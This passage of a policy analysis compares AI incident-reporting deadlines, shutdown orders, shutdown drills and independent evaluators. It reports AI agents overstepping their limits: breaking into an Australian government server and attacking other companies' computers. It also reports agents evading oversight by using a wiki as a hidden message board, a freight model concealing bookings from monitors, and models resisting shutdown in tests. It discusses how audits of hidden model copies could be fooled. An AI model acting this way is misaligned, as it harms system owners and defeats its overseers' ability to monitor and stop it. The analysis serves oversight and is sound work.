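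The same calculation supports a fast review afterward. At $132 million a day, a needless shutdown costs almost $4 billion in a month. Reviewing the order while the model stays off adds no danger from that model, so most protections for the company reduce safety only slightly. Congress could require the Secretary to provide written reasons and the unclassified evidence within a day, and require the D.C. Circuit to rule on a request for a stay within a week. It could also make an order lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so secrecy is not a good reason to exclude them from the review.

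An automatic stay would do more harm than good, because a company could then turn a dangerous model back on just by filing a petition. A shutdown order with a tight expiry date may end before the judges understand the evidence, so they should be able to extend it for a few days without deciding the whole case.

None of this would compensate a company for an unjustified shutdown. The rejected British amendment would have let the High Court award compensation, and Congress could give courts the same power. But officials might hesitate in a real emergency if every mistake led to a large payout. Limiting compensation to orders given in bad faith would avoid most of that problem, though bad faith is hard to prove.

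## How quickly must a company report an incident, and what does a shorter deadline cost?

The laws and bills give a company between 24 hours and 15 days to report a serious AI incident. A shorter deadline adds fairly little burden if the first report can be brief, and it could give officials several more days to stop a model that is still doing harm. But most of these deadlines start only when the company discovers the incident or has good reason to suspect it. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the company took almost eight weeks to notice and another four to tell the government.

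Officials with the power to order a shutdown depend on companies' reports because they rarely see what happens inside a company. Users will notice if a public chatbot starts giving out instructions for making a bomb, but if an agent working on the company's own servers gets onto someone else's, the only record may be in the company's logs. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature found that timely reports are essential for authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

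### The deadlines

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| | | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Recommendations, not law | 48 hours | Depends on the bill that follows | Government agencies |
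| New York RAISE Act | Law, signed in December 2025 | 72 hours | Knowledge or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, not passed | 15 days | Becoming aware | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill, not passed | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Secretary of Commerce |
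| FRONTIER Act | House bill, not passed | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| | | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery | A law enforcement agency |
| EU AI Act | In force | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | Same as the AI Act |

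Companies can sign the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act, as OpenAI has done. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The deadline is longer for a death than for a security breach, presumably because it can take longer to work out whether a model contributed to a death.

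Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a company must warn a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. Law enforcement can't order a shutdown, though, and the Commerce Department, which could, might not be told for another two days. The bill should require the company to send the urgent warning to both.

The only precise emergency deadline in the AI Incident Reporting Act, another U.S. House bill, is also 48 hours, but it applies to the Commerce Department. The Secretary would have that long to tell ten congressional leaders about a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The Secretary would also have to require faster reports from companies in such cases, but the bill doesn't set a number of hours.

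The AI Kill Switch Act's 30-day cure period may effectively extend its 15-day reporting deadline. A company that reported on day 25 could argue that the ten-day delay was trivial and that it owed nothing.

### What counts as an incident

A short deadline does nothing for an incident that the law doesn't cover. SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident: 

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
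- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this list until it led to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act uses the same list but drops the requirement of death or injury for stolen weights and loss of control. That change probably matters more than cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

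The amended RAISE Act uses much the same definition as SB 53. Responding to news that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover OpenAI's recent incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that European rules don't clearly cover the wiki incident either, because the EU code's deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and the agents' use of the wiki is not obviously one or the other.

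The AI Incident Reporting Act has the broadest list of reportable incidents. It covers attempts by an AI to evade oversight, resist shutdown or get unauthorized access to other systems, whether or not they cause damage. It covers dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, so Anthropic might have had to report Mythos 5 before anyone misused it. It also covers near misses, in which only luck prevented serious harm. If an agent tried to shut down a power station and failed because the station was already offline for repairs, the developer would have to report it.

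Moran's bill also handles testing better than the AI Kill Switch Act, which excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". Moran's bill excludes behavior only if an evaluation was designed to provoke it, the model was not in production use, and the behavior doesn't suggest that the model would act the same way there. If an agent broke into a real company's servers during a test, that would not be excluded. However, the reporting duty would apply only to models the Commerce Department designates, and the department would have 180 days after enactment to do so.

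### The Medicare breach

Documents that Australia's government tabled in parliament in November let us see how these deadlines would have worked in a real case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline in Australian time.

Early on Friday, June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance program. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

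OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, explaining that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password and had used it to read internal program files and create a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model saw patient records or other personal information.

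The breach therefore went unreported for 83 days, 54 of them before OpenAI is known to have discovered it and 29 after. The next table shows when each rule would have required a report if it had applied. It omits the 24-hour deadlines because nobody was in physical danger.

| Deadline | Text | Due date, counting from discovery (August 12) | Days before OpenAI's email | Due date, counting from the breach (June 19) |
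|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | California's recommendations | August 14 | 27 | June 21 |
| 72 hours | FRONTIER Act, RAISE Act | August 15 | 26 | June 22 |
| 5 days | EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 17 | 24 | June 24 |
| 7 days | AI Incident Reporting Act | August 19 | 22 | June 26 |
| 15 days | SB 53, AI Kill Switch Act | August 27 | 14 | July 4 |

OpenAI would have missed every one of these deadlines by at least two weeks. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would have brought the report forward by 13 days, while discovering the breach on the day it happened would have brought it forward by 54. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the law counts from discovery. Counting from the incident would have made the report due on July 4, five days before OpenAI's agents began attacking other companies'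 computers in the Hugging Face affair, instead of August 27.

A company can't report a breach it hasn't discovered, so legislators can't simply start the reporting deadline at the breach. But they could require companies to review their agents' activity within a set time, which would limit the delay before discovery, the longer of the two delays.

Few of the rules would clearly have covered the breach. SB 53 would not have, because nobody died or got hurt. It is unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have, because of the same doubts about testing and unreleased models that arose with the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act covers "loss of control", which describes an agent hacking a government server reasonably well. The AI Incident Reporting Act fits best, since it mentions unauthorized access and the agent's task, which was about medical spending, was not designed to provoke hacking.

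Even a prompt report might not have reached Australia. None of the reporting duties in the table requires a company to warn the victim. SB 53 lets California officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or the owners of the affected computers. By September it was far too late to stop the agent, but Services Australia still had a security hole in its server that someone else could have found. A company should have to tell the owner of a system its model has broken into when it tells the authorities.

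### A fast report to a slow recipient

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff first saw it more than 35 hours later, during a daily check. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email, according to Information Age. An agency that takes nine days to pass on a warning would lose most of the time that a 48-hour deadline saves.

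This was partly OpenAI's fault, because a company that knows its agent has broken into a government server should phone someone. But a law can also help by giving companies one reporting address that staff monitor day and night. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require officials to set up a reporting mechanism, but neither requires anyone to read the reports within a set time.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* examines companies' reporting obligations and the government's procedures for escalating a warning. Its third recommendation asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior the developer did not intend. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting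 After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says that Australia will move toward mandatory reporting. But the recommendation is only to consider such reporting, so accepting it creates no duty to report. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the proposals set no reporting rule or start date. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Who in the company has to know?

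It can be unclear when a company has "discovered" an incident, because one of its thousands of employees may see a warning sign long before anyone in charge understands it. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, the leaders who handled the server failure in early July did not realize that the agents had a message board, although an internal team had seen an agent using it in late May.

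If the 15 days to report had been counted from late May, based on what the team knew then, the report would have been due by mid-June, before the Medicare breach. If they had been counted only from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it would have been due on August 4. Choosing between these start dates moves the deadline by about seven weeks, far more than any proposed cut in the number of days would.

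Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident. This suggests that OpenAI's deadline would have run from the day it made that connection, not from the warning signs its staff had seen weeks earlier. OpenAI disclosed its role one day after making the connection, so it would have easily met the five-day deadline.

The FRONTIER Act has the best wording. Its reporting period starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company couldn't gain time by collecting the evidence and putting off the conclusion. The AI Incident Reporting Act's wording is a little weaker because it depends on whether the company "knows, or reasonably believes" that something has happened, and managers could say they had seen the facts but did not yet believe them.

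Neither bill specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. Courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their jobs as known to the company, which would support the earlier date. But that can be harsh, because an engineer who finds odd messages in a folder can't be expected to recognize a loss of control. If every oddity started a 72-hour clock, companies would also report many false alarms. A sensible rule would start the clock when the facts reached anyone whose job includes monitoring models or responding to incidents, and would require other staff to pass on anything suspicious within a day. In the Hugging Face case, the June 27 alert reached on-call staff. If it gave them enough to suspect an incident, this rule would have made a 72-hour report due on June 30 and a seven-day report due on July 4. Both dates fall before the attack on Hugging Face, while the 15-day deadline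 does not.

### What a shorter deadline costs

The direct cost of a shorter deadline is staff time. Suppose companies file 1,000 reports a year, and ten of them involve a model still doing $1 million of damage a day that officials could stop. If companies always use the full time allowed, cutting the deadline from 15 days to two prevents up to $130 million of damage a year. If rushing each report costs the company and the government an extra $10,000, the total is $10 million a year. Even one such case a year would make the shorter deadline worthwhile.

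These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, because writing a report costs far less than letting an attack run for two weeks. Mistakes could cost more. After two days, a company may not know whether it is dealing with a rogue agent, a human hacker or a faulty log. If incomplete reports led officials to order just one needless one-day shutdown a year, it could cost a large developer and its customers $132 million, on the figures used earlier, which would cancel the whole gain from faster reporting.

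A short deadline can also slow the response to an incident. The engineers who understand the incident well enough to describe it are the same people who have to contain it, and lawyers will want to check the report. This could delay the shutdown itself at a small developer with three people on call, though it is only a nuisance for one with a large legal department.

The number of reports is a separate problem, and it depends more on how the law defines an incident than on the deadline. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million contained something reportable, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. If the law also covered every agent that took an improper shortcut, and one run in 10,000 did so, there would be about 100,000 reports, or 274 a day if spread over a year, and officials could easily miss a serious incident among them. The AI Kill Switch Act's broad definition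 of loss of control creates this risk, although its exclusion for testing would remove many of the cases.

If companies had to report only disasters, as is nearly the case under SB 53, officials would avoid getting too many reports to handle, but they would lose the early warning that smaller incidents provide. It would be better to set deadlines by urgency. A company should notify officials immediately if an agent has reached an outsider's computer, interfered with a shutdown or copied its own weights. It could list less urgent incidents, such as an agent cutting corners, in a monthly summary that officials could search for patterns. Under a similar rule in the FRONTIER Act, large developers would normally send Commerce a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

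### A short notice first, a full report later

A company can avoid most of the conflict between speed and accuracy by sending a brief notice early and a full report once it has investigated. Under the EU code, a company sends an initial report by the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Incident Reporting Act likewise requires an initial report and then supplements as new facts emerge, and it directs the Commerce Department to design rules that let companies report before they know everything.

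SB 53 lets a company amend its report later but doesn't require it to. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. SB 53's fifteen-day deadline is long for so little information, so the 48 hours proposed in California, according to Lost Coast Outpost, seems reasonable. The AI Kill Switch Act requires one report and doesn't specify what it must contain.

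An early notice needs to include which model is involved, what it appears to have done, whether it is still running, whose systems it has reached and whom to call. An engineer could write that in half an hour. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a notice by August 14 that was almost as useful as the email it sent four weeks later.

The main objection to a short deadline is that officials might overreact to a short, hurried notice. The law could guard against this by limiting what they can order on the basis of that notice alone. The Secretary might be able to order a company to preserve evidence, suspend the accounts involved or throttle the model, but would need more evidence to shut it down for everyone. If an attack were clearly under way, officials could usually get that evidence within hours by questioning the company or the victims. Companies also need to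 know that an honest mistake in the first notice won't count against them, or their lawyers will delay the notice until just before the deadline.

### The incentive not to look

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it went back through old runs. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company that never reviews its old runs would never have to report such a breach. The more carefully a company searches, the more incidents it has to report and the worse it looks next to competitors that don't search. If a regulator punished OpenAI for the 54 days before August 12, other developers might decide not to search their old logs.

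Starting the clock on reasonable belief doesn't solve this, because a company that lacks the facts can't form that belief. A court could hold a company to what it should have known, but that would be slow and hard to prove. Requiring monitoring would be more direct. If a company had to keep its agents' logs for, say, a year and check runs with internet access within seven days, officials could punish it for failing to look without having to show what it would have found. The law could then be more lenient about incidents found in older records, as long as the company reported them promptly. OpenAI would have deserved that leniency for the first 54 days but not for the next 29.

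A company may also find an incident and choose not to report it. The fine for hiding it can easily be smaller than the revenue the company would lose if the report led to a shutdown, and the report can also give officials evidence for fining the company. The texts deal with this second problem very differently.

Moran's bill gives companies the strongest protection. Nobody in a civil, criminal or administrative case could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action. Agencies could still use the information to respond to a danger, Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting duty, and anyone could use independently obtained evidence to hold the company liable.

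These exceptions are well chosen, since a shutdown order responds to a danger, while a fine punishes past conduct. Homeland Security could probably rely on a report to suspend a model but not to punish the company for losing control of it. A state attorney general could still demand the original logs, because the bill protects only the report and material created solely to prepare it. But the two sides would argue over whether investigators had found something independently or had known where to look because of the report. A company could also report an incident just before a lawsuit to make the state's case harder.

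The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no such protection. Instead, it requires the Secretary to consider whether a company "voluntarily disclosed" a violation when setting a fine. This may not encourage many incident reports, because a covered incident is not in itself a violation and a report that the law requires is not obviously voluntary. The clause would help a company that admitted to a broken off switch or a missed deadline. But a company that reported an incident on time would have no violation to disclose, so it would gain nothing from the clause, and its report might lead to a shutdown order.

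A better incentive would be to let prompt reporting lead to a milder order. The Secretary could be required to start with the mildest measure likely to work if the company had reported within 48 hours and had already contained the problem. Companies would have a commercial reason to report early, and officials would give up little, because they could still impose a stricter measure if the first one failed.

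### Confidential reports and public knowledge

All three federal bills and SB 53 keep reports out of public view to some degree. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt nonpublic information from federal, state and local open-records laws. SB 53 exempts both incident reports and employees' reports from California's public records law. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials with a need to know and to state attorneys general who opt in. Because those attorneys general could also sue for penalties, a company might be less frank in its reports to Commerce than it would be under Moran's bill.

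There is a good reason to keep a breach secret at first. Publicly describing the security flaw in the Medicare portal before Services Australia had fixed it would have told criminals where to look. Government staff worried about this, and in their messages they discussed whether OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

That reason disappears once someone has fixed the flaw, but the exemptions have no end date. The public would get only anonymized yearly summaries, from California starting in January 2027 and, if the FRONTIER Act passed, from Commerce starting in January 2028. There are so few frontier developers that it will be hard to anonymize the summaries without removing most of the useful detail. Other companies need that detail too, because an agent that escapes through a package server at one developer may be able to do the same at another. A rule requiring companies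 to publish an account of the incident within 90 days of fixing the problem, with security-sensitive parts removed, would serve them better.

Companies disclose some incidents voluntarily. OpenAI emailed Services Australia although no AI law required it to. In September it also released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary plan for disclosing unintended behavior, along with six reports covering the previous six months. But Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI had kept the wiki incident quiet for weeks while its executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in, and discussed it publicly only after Reuters had reported it. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, which is a fair excuse for inconsistent reports but a weak one for not disclosing an incident at all.

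Research supports mandatory reporting, though mostly by argument rather than measurement. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom relied on a group of academics for advice on what should replace it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a system for reporting harms that appear after a model's release, arguing that even perfectly designed safety rules can't prevent every bad outcome. They also argued that existing regulators could often act on the problems reported. For example, a health regulator could respond to a faulty medical tool without any new AI law. The Medicare breach shows a limit of their focus on released models, because it involved an internal agent.

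### Employees who speak up

When a company hides an incident, an employee may be the only other source of information about it. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who warn the authorities or their own managers about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee on their response. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended clear whistleblower protection as a way to learn what companies don't disclose.

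The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, such as one who watches monitoring alerts overnight, and researchers who quit before speaking out. California's November recommendations would extend it to contractors and former employees. Former employees are often the most willing to talk, but a company can still threaten to sue them over confidentiality.

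Company policies can go further than the law in some ways. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says retaliation includes subtle pressure, such as repeatedly isolating someone who raised a concern in good faith. That is useful because a company can punish an employee without firing them. But the company interprets its own policy, and an employee who wants to report its leaders needs protection that those leaders can't take away.

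The AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act contain no whistleblower protection. Suppose Corvane's managers decide to hide the March incident, in which its freight model concealed bookings from the monitoring software, and the engineer who stopped the model wants to tell Homeland Security. SB 53's whistleblower protection might not apply, because a few hidden bookings are hardly a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a state or federal statute. If the AI Kill Switch Act were in force, hiding the incident for more than 15 days would be such a violation. An engineer in San Francisco could then report it with some confidence of being protected, but a colleague in a state with weaker employment law might lose their job for doing the same. Congress could protect both by adding a whistleblower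 clause to whichever bill it takes up next.

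## How can officials check that a shutdown control works and that an order was obeyed?

Officials can easily check that a public chatbot has stopped answering, but it is much harder to check that the company has also stopped the copies its own staff use. Nobody can find every copy of a model whose weights are public or stolen. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to verify a shutdown after an order, but it wouldn't require companies to show beforehand that their controls work. Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic in October 2026 and are starting at OpenAI. They could do some of these checks, though for now the companies decide what the evaluators see.

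### Which copies a developer can stop

A frontier model can run in many places at once, so an inspector first needs a list of them.

| Where the model runs | Can the developer stop it? | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Servers the developer owns or rents, for customers | Yes | Send requests from ordinary accounts; examine server logs |
| Another company's cloud service | Usually, with that company's help | Send requests through the service; examine the cloud company's logs |
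| A customer's own hardware | Only through a remote control or an expiring license | Visit the customer |
| Servers for the developer's staff and internal agents | Yes | Examine logs and chip records; question employees |
| Anywhere, from published or stolen weights | No | No reliable way |

Shutdown orders are more complicated when one company develops a model and another sells access to it through its cloud, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic's models. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a cloud company that earned at least $500 million a year from such a model. Below that amount, the order would bind only the developer, and a quick shutdown might depend on the developer's contract with the cloud company.

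Some customers want to run a model on computers with no internet connection, which a stop command can't reach. The developer could give them a license that must be renewed every day, then stop the model by ending the renewals. But a hospital with such a license would lose the model whenever its connection failed for a day. Bhargava, the lawyer TechTarget interviewed, expects model developers to do most of the work of building shutdown controls, because ordinary customers can't access the internals of the systems they buy.

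No one can control a model's weights once they are published. OpenAI acknowledges that after it releases an open-weight model, attackers could retrain it to remove its safety training, and the company could neither add protections nor revoke access. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't clearly address this problem. It requires a company to be able to "shut down such technology" but, unlike SB 1047, doesn't limit the duty to copies under the company's control. Read literally, this would stop any covered company from publishing a covered model's weights, since it couldn't meet the duty afterward. A court would more likely apply the duty only to copies the company runs. CISA should settle the question in its rule, because whether to ban publishing weights is an important decision that should be made deliberately.

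Officials who worry about an open-weight model therefore have to act before the company publishes it. Afterward, they can ask websites to remove the file and cloud companies to cut off customers who run it. That would stop some casual users, but not a criminal group that has already copied the file to its own machines.

### Drills before an order

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, CISA would have 90 days after enactment to write the rule on shutdown controls and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. Neither the rule nor the standards would have to include a drill. The Secretary of Homeland Security could subpoena a company's test records, but a company that had never tested its controls would have none. The rejected British amendment was better on this point because it would have required data center operators to hold regular drills.

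In a useful drill, an inspector would name a model without warning the engineers and time how long they took to stop it. The inspector would then send requests from accounts the company didn't recognize, and pick servers at random to see whether the model was still running on them. If the stop command had missed a fraction m of the servers, a check of n random servers would find at least one of them with probability

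1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If the command missed 1% of the servers, checking 100 at random would reveal the fault 63% of the time, and checking 300 would reveal it 95% of the time. If it missed only 0.1%, the inspector would have to check about 3,000 servers for the same 95% chance. Random checks also can't find servers that are missing from the company's list. Corvane, the invented freight company, could easily have left its rented servers abroad off such a list. An inspector should therefore compare the list with cloud invoices, electricity bills and records of chip purchases.

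Drills on a live service annoy customers more than they cost the company. Stopping everything Anthropic runs for ten minutes would interrupt about $1.5 million of revenue at its October revenue rate, and the company would keep much of that because many customers pay by subscription. It could stop one region at a time and move customers to another, although this wouldn't test whether it could stop every region at once. A full drill would be least disruptive just before a model's release, when the model has no customers. A law could require a drill then and once a year afterward. Since models have sometimes resisted shutdown in controlled tests, the stop command should run on systems the model can't reach.

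### Checking that the company obeyed

The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require officials to use "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review" to verify a company's confirmation that it had carried out an order. If the company never confirmed this, officials could still investigate, but the bill wouldn't require them to. It also wouldn't require a second check, so officials could miss a later restart unless they kept checking until they lifted the order.

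Telemetry is the easiest evidence to collect continuously. Busy chips use far more electricity than idle ones, so a data center's power use should fall when a large model stops. But a sensible company would give the idle chips other work, and power use would rise again. So officials would need records of which model each chip was running, and the company itself produces those records.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose auditing companies' chip use to verify that they are devoting less computing power to making models more capable. Officials could adapt the method to shutdowns. Each company would log every task its chips perform, including the model, the user and the hours of chip time, and auditors would check the log. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even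 if a company tried hard to deceive the auditors.

An error of 6% is tolerable for measuring how a company divides its computing power, but too large for proving that a model is off. If a company had a million chips, 6% would be 60,000, enough to hide more than 900 copies of a model that needed 64 chips per copy. Telemetry could confirm that the company had stopped serving millions of customers, but it couldn't rule out a few copies working for the company itself.

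On-site inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the stored weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it later to check that the company had preserved the version involved in the incident. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a second copy running elsewhere, but employees might, because a company would probably need several engineers to keep a secret copy running. The bill lets the Secretary require testimony under oath, which may work better than telemetry for finding a hidden copy.

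### Who could do the checking?

California has a law on who may verify AI systems, but it doesn't require anyone to use these verifiers. Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates the state's registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the agency to consider whether an organization has enough technical experts and is free from control by the company it assesses. The company may pay for its assessment at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

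Companies pay their financial auditors in much the same way, and the same problem can arise. If developers choose their own verifiers, a verifier that often gives failing results may lose business to a more lenient one. The agency must write procedures for suspending verifiers that have conflicts of interest or fall below proper standards, which should reduce this risk.

The larger problem is that Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary, and the law expressly doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. Its one modest incentive is that if someone sues over harm from a model, the court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Even if the legislature makes the "verified" shutdown plans in California's November recommendations mandatory in 2027, the state might not designate anyone who could verify them until 2028.

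Anthropic and OpenAI have given independent evaluators access sooner. Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes, the team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

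The first results show how much redactions can matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators gave their main conclusions about risk freely, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Redactions would do less damage to a report on a shutdown drill, because the main findings would be how long the shutdown took and which copies the command missed. Even so, CISA should get the unredacted report.

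Donations fund METR, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free credits to use them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation, to run a model from the same family as those involved in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An evaluator that can't afford to work without a company's help is in a weak position if the company withdraws it, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

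Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke its access. METR itself discloses the social ties. The point about access is the most serious, because Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and a bank can't remove its examiners. Congress could give evaluators a similar legal right to stay.

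Anthropic has also turned to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. That would solve the staffing problem, but Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with developers.

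OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the company has signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for these assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert controls during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and many records of past training and test runs. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

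Sam Altman promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this work and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the program but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, and the limits would matter in a shutdown check because an inspector looking for a hidden copy would most want to talk to the employees managers hadn't approved.

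None of these programs seems to include a shutdown drill. The closest is a plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* for evaluators to monitor several measurements, including how well the company can oversee its agents and intervene in their actions. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to run drills too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Similarly, testing a shutdown control only on the public service wouldn't reveal whether it exists for a research prototype.

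| Who checks | Status in December 2026 | What they can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security, under the AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, not passed | Telemetry, records and company sites after an order | Taxpayers |
| Verification organizations under SB 813 | Law signed; criteria due by January 2028 | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The developer may pay, at market rates |
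| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary; began in October 2026 | Internal tools, with access like an employee's | Donors; AI companies provide free use of models |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Voluntary; announced in September 2026 | Planned access like an employee's | Anthropic and Accenture are both investing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Voluntary six-week pilot | Selected models, tests and records | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |

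### Would a shutdown control give attackers a new target?

An attacker who wants to disrupt American hospitals, banks and water systems currently has to break into many of them separately. If they all come to rely on agents built on the same model, a single command at the developer could stop all those agents. Hostile governments would know from a shutdown law that each large developer has such a command, and CISA's published standards might reveal roughly how it works. A government could break in quietly and wait to use the command until a war began. Even without a break-in, a forged Homeland Security order threatening penalties of $20 million a day could persuade a tired engineer to shut down the model.

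CyberScoop calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, a weakness deliberately built into a system, and compares it to the Clipper Chip. Researchers found a serious flaw in that chip in 1994, a year after the National Security Agency developed it, according to the article.

The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the shutdown control with the company, not the government. CyberScoop concedes another difference: the chip threatened the privacy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. People notice an outage immediately and engineers can usually reverse it, though an outage at a hospital can still kill someone. A spy might listen to calls for years without anyone knowing.

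The 1994 flaw also supports the argument less well than CyberScoop suggests. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could forge the data that gave the government access, and so keep their calls encrypted while locking officials out. The government's control had failed when officials needed it, which is a better reason to test a shutdown control than to go without one.

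The critics have a much stronger case about models on customers' own hardware, because companies can already turn off the models they host. If CISA made developers build a remote control into a power company's private installation, the control would create a new path into that company's network. It would be safer to leave the switch with the power company and require the company to use it when ordered. For this to work, the AI Kill Switch Act would have to cover such customers directly, and it mostly doesn't now.

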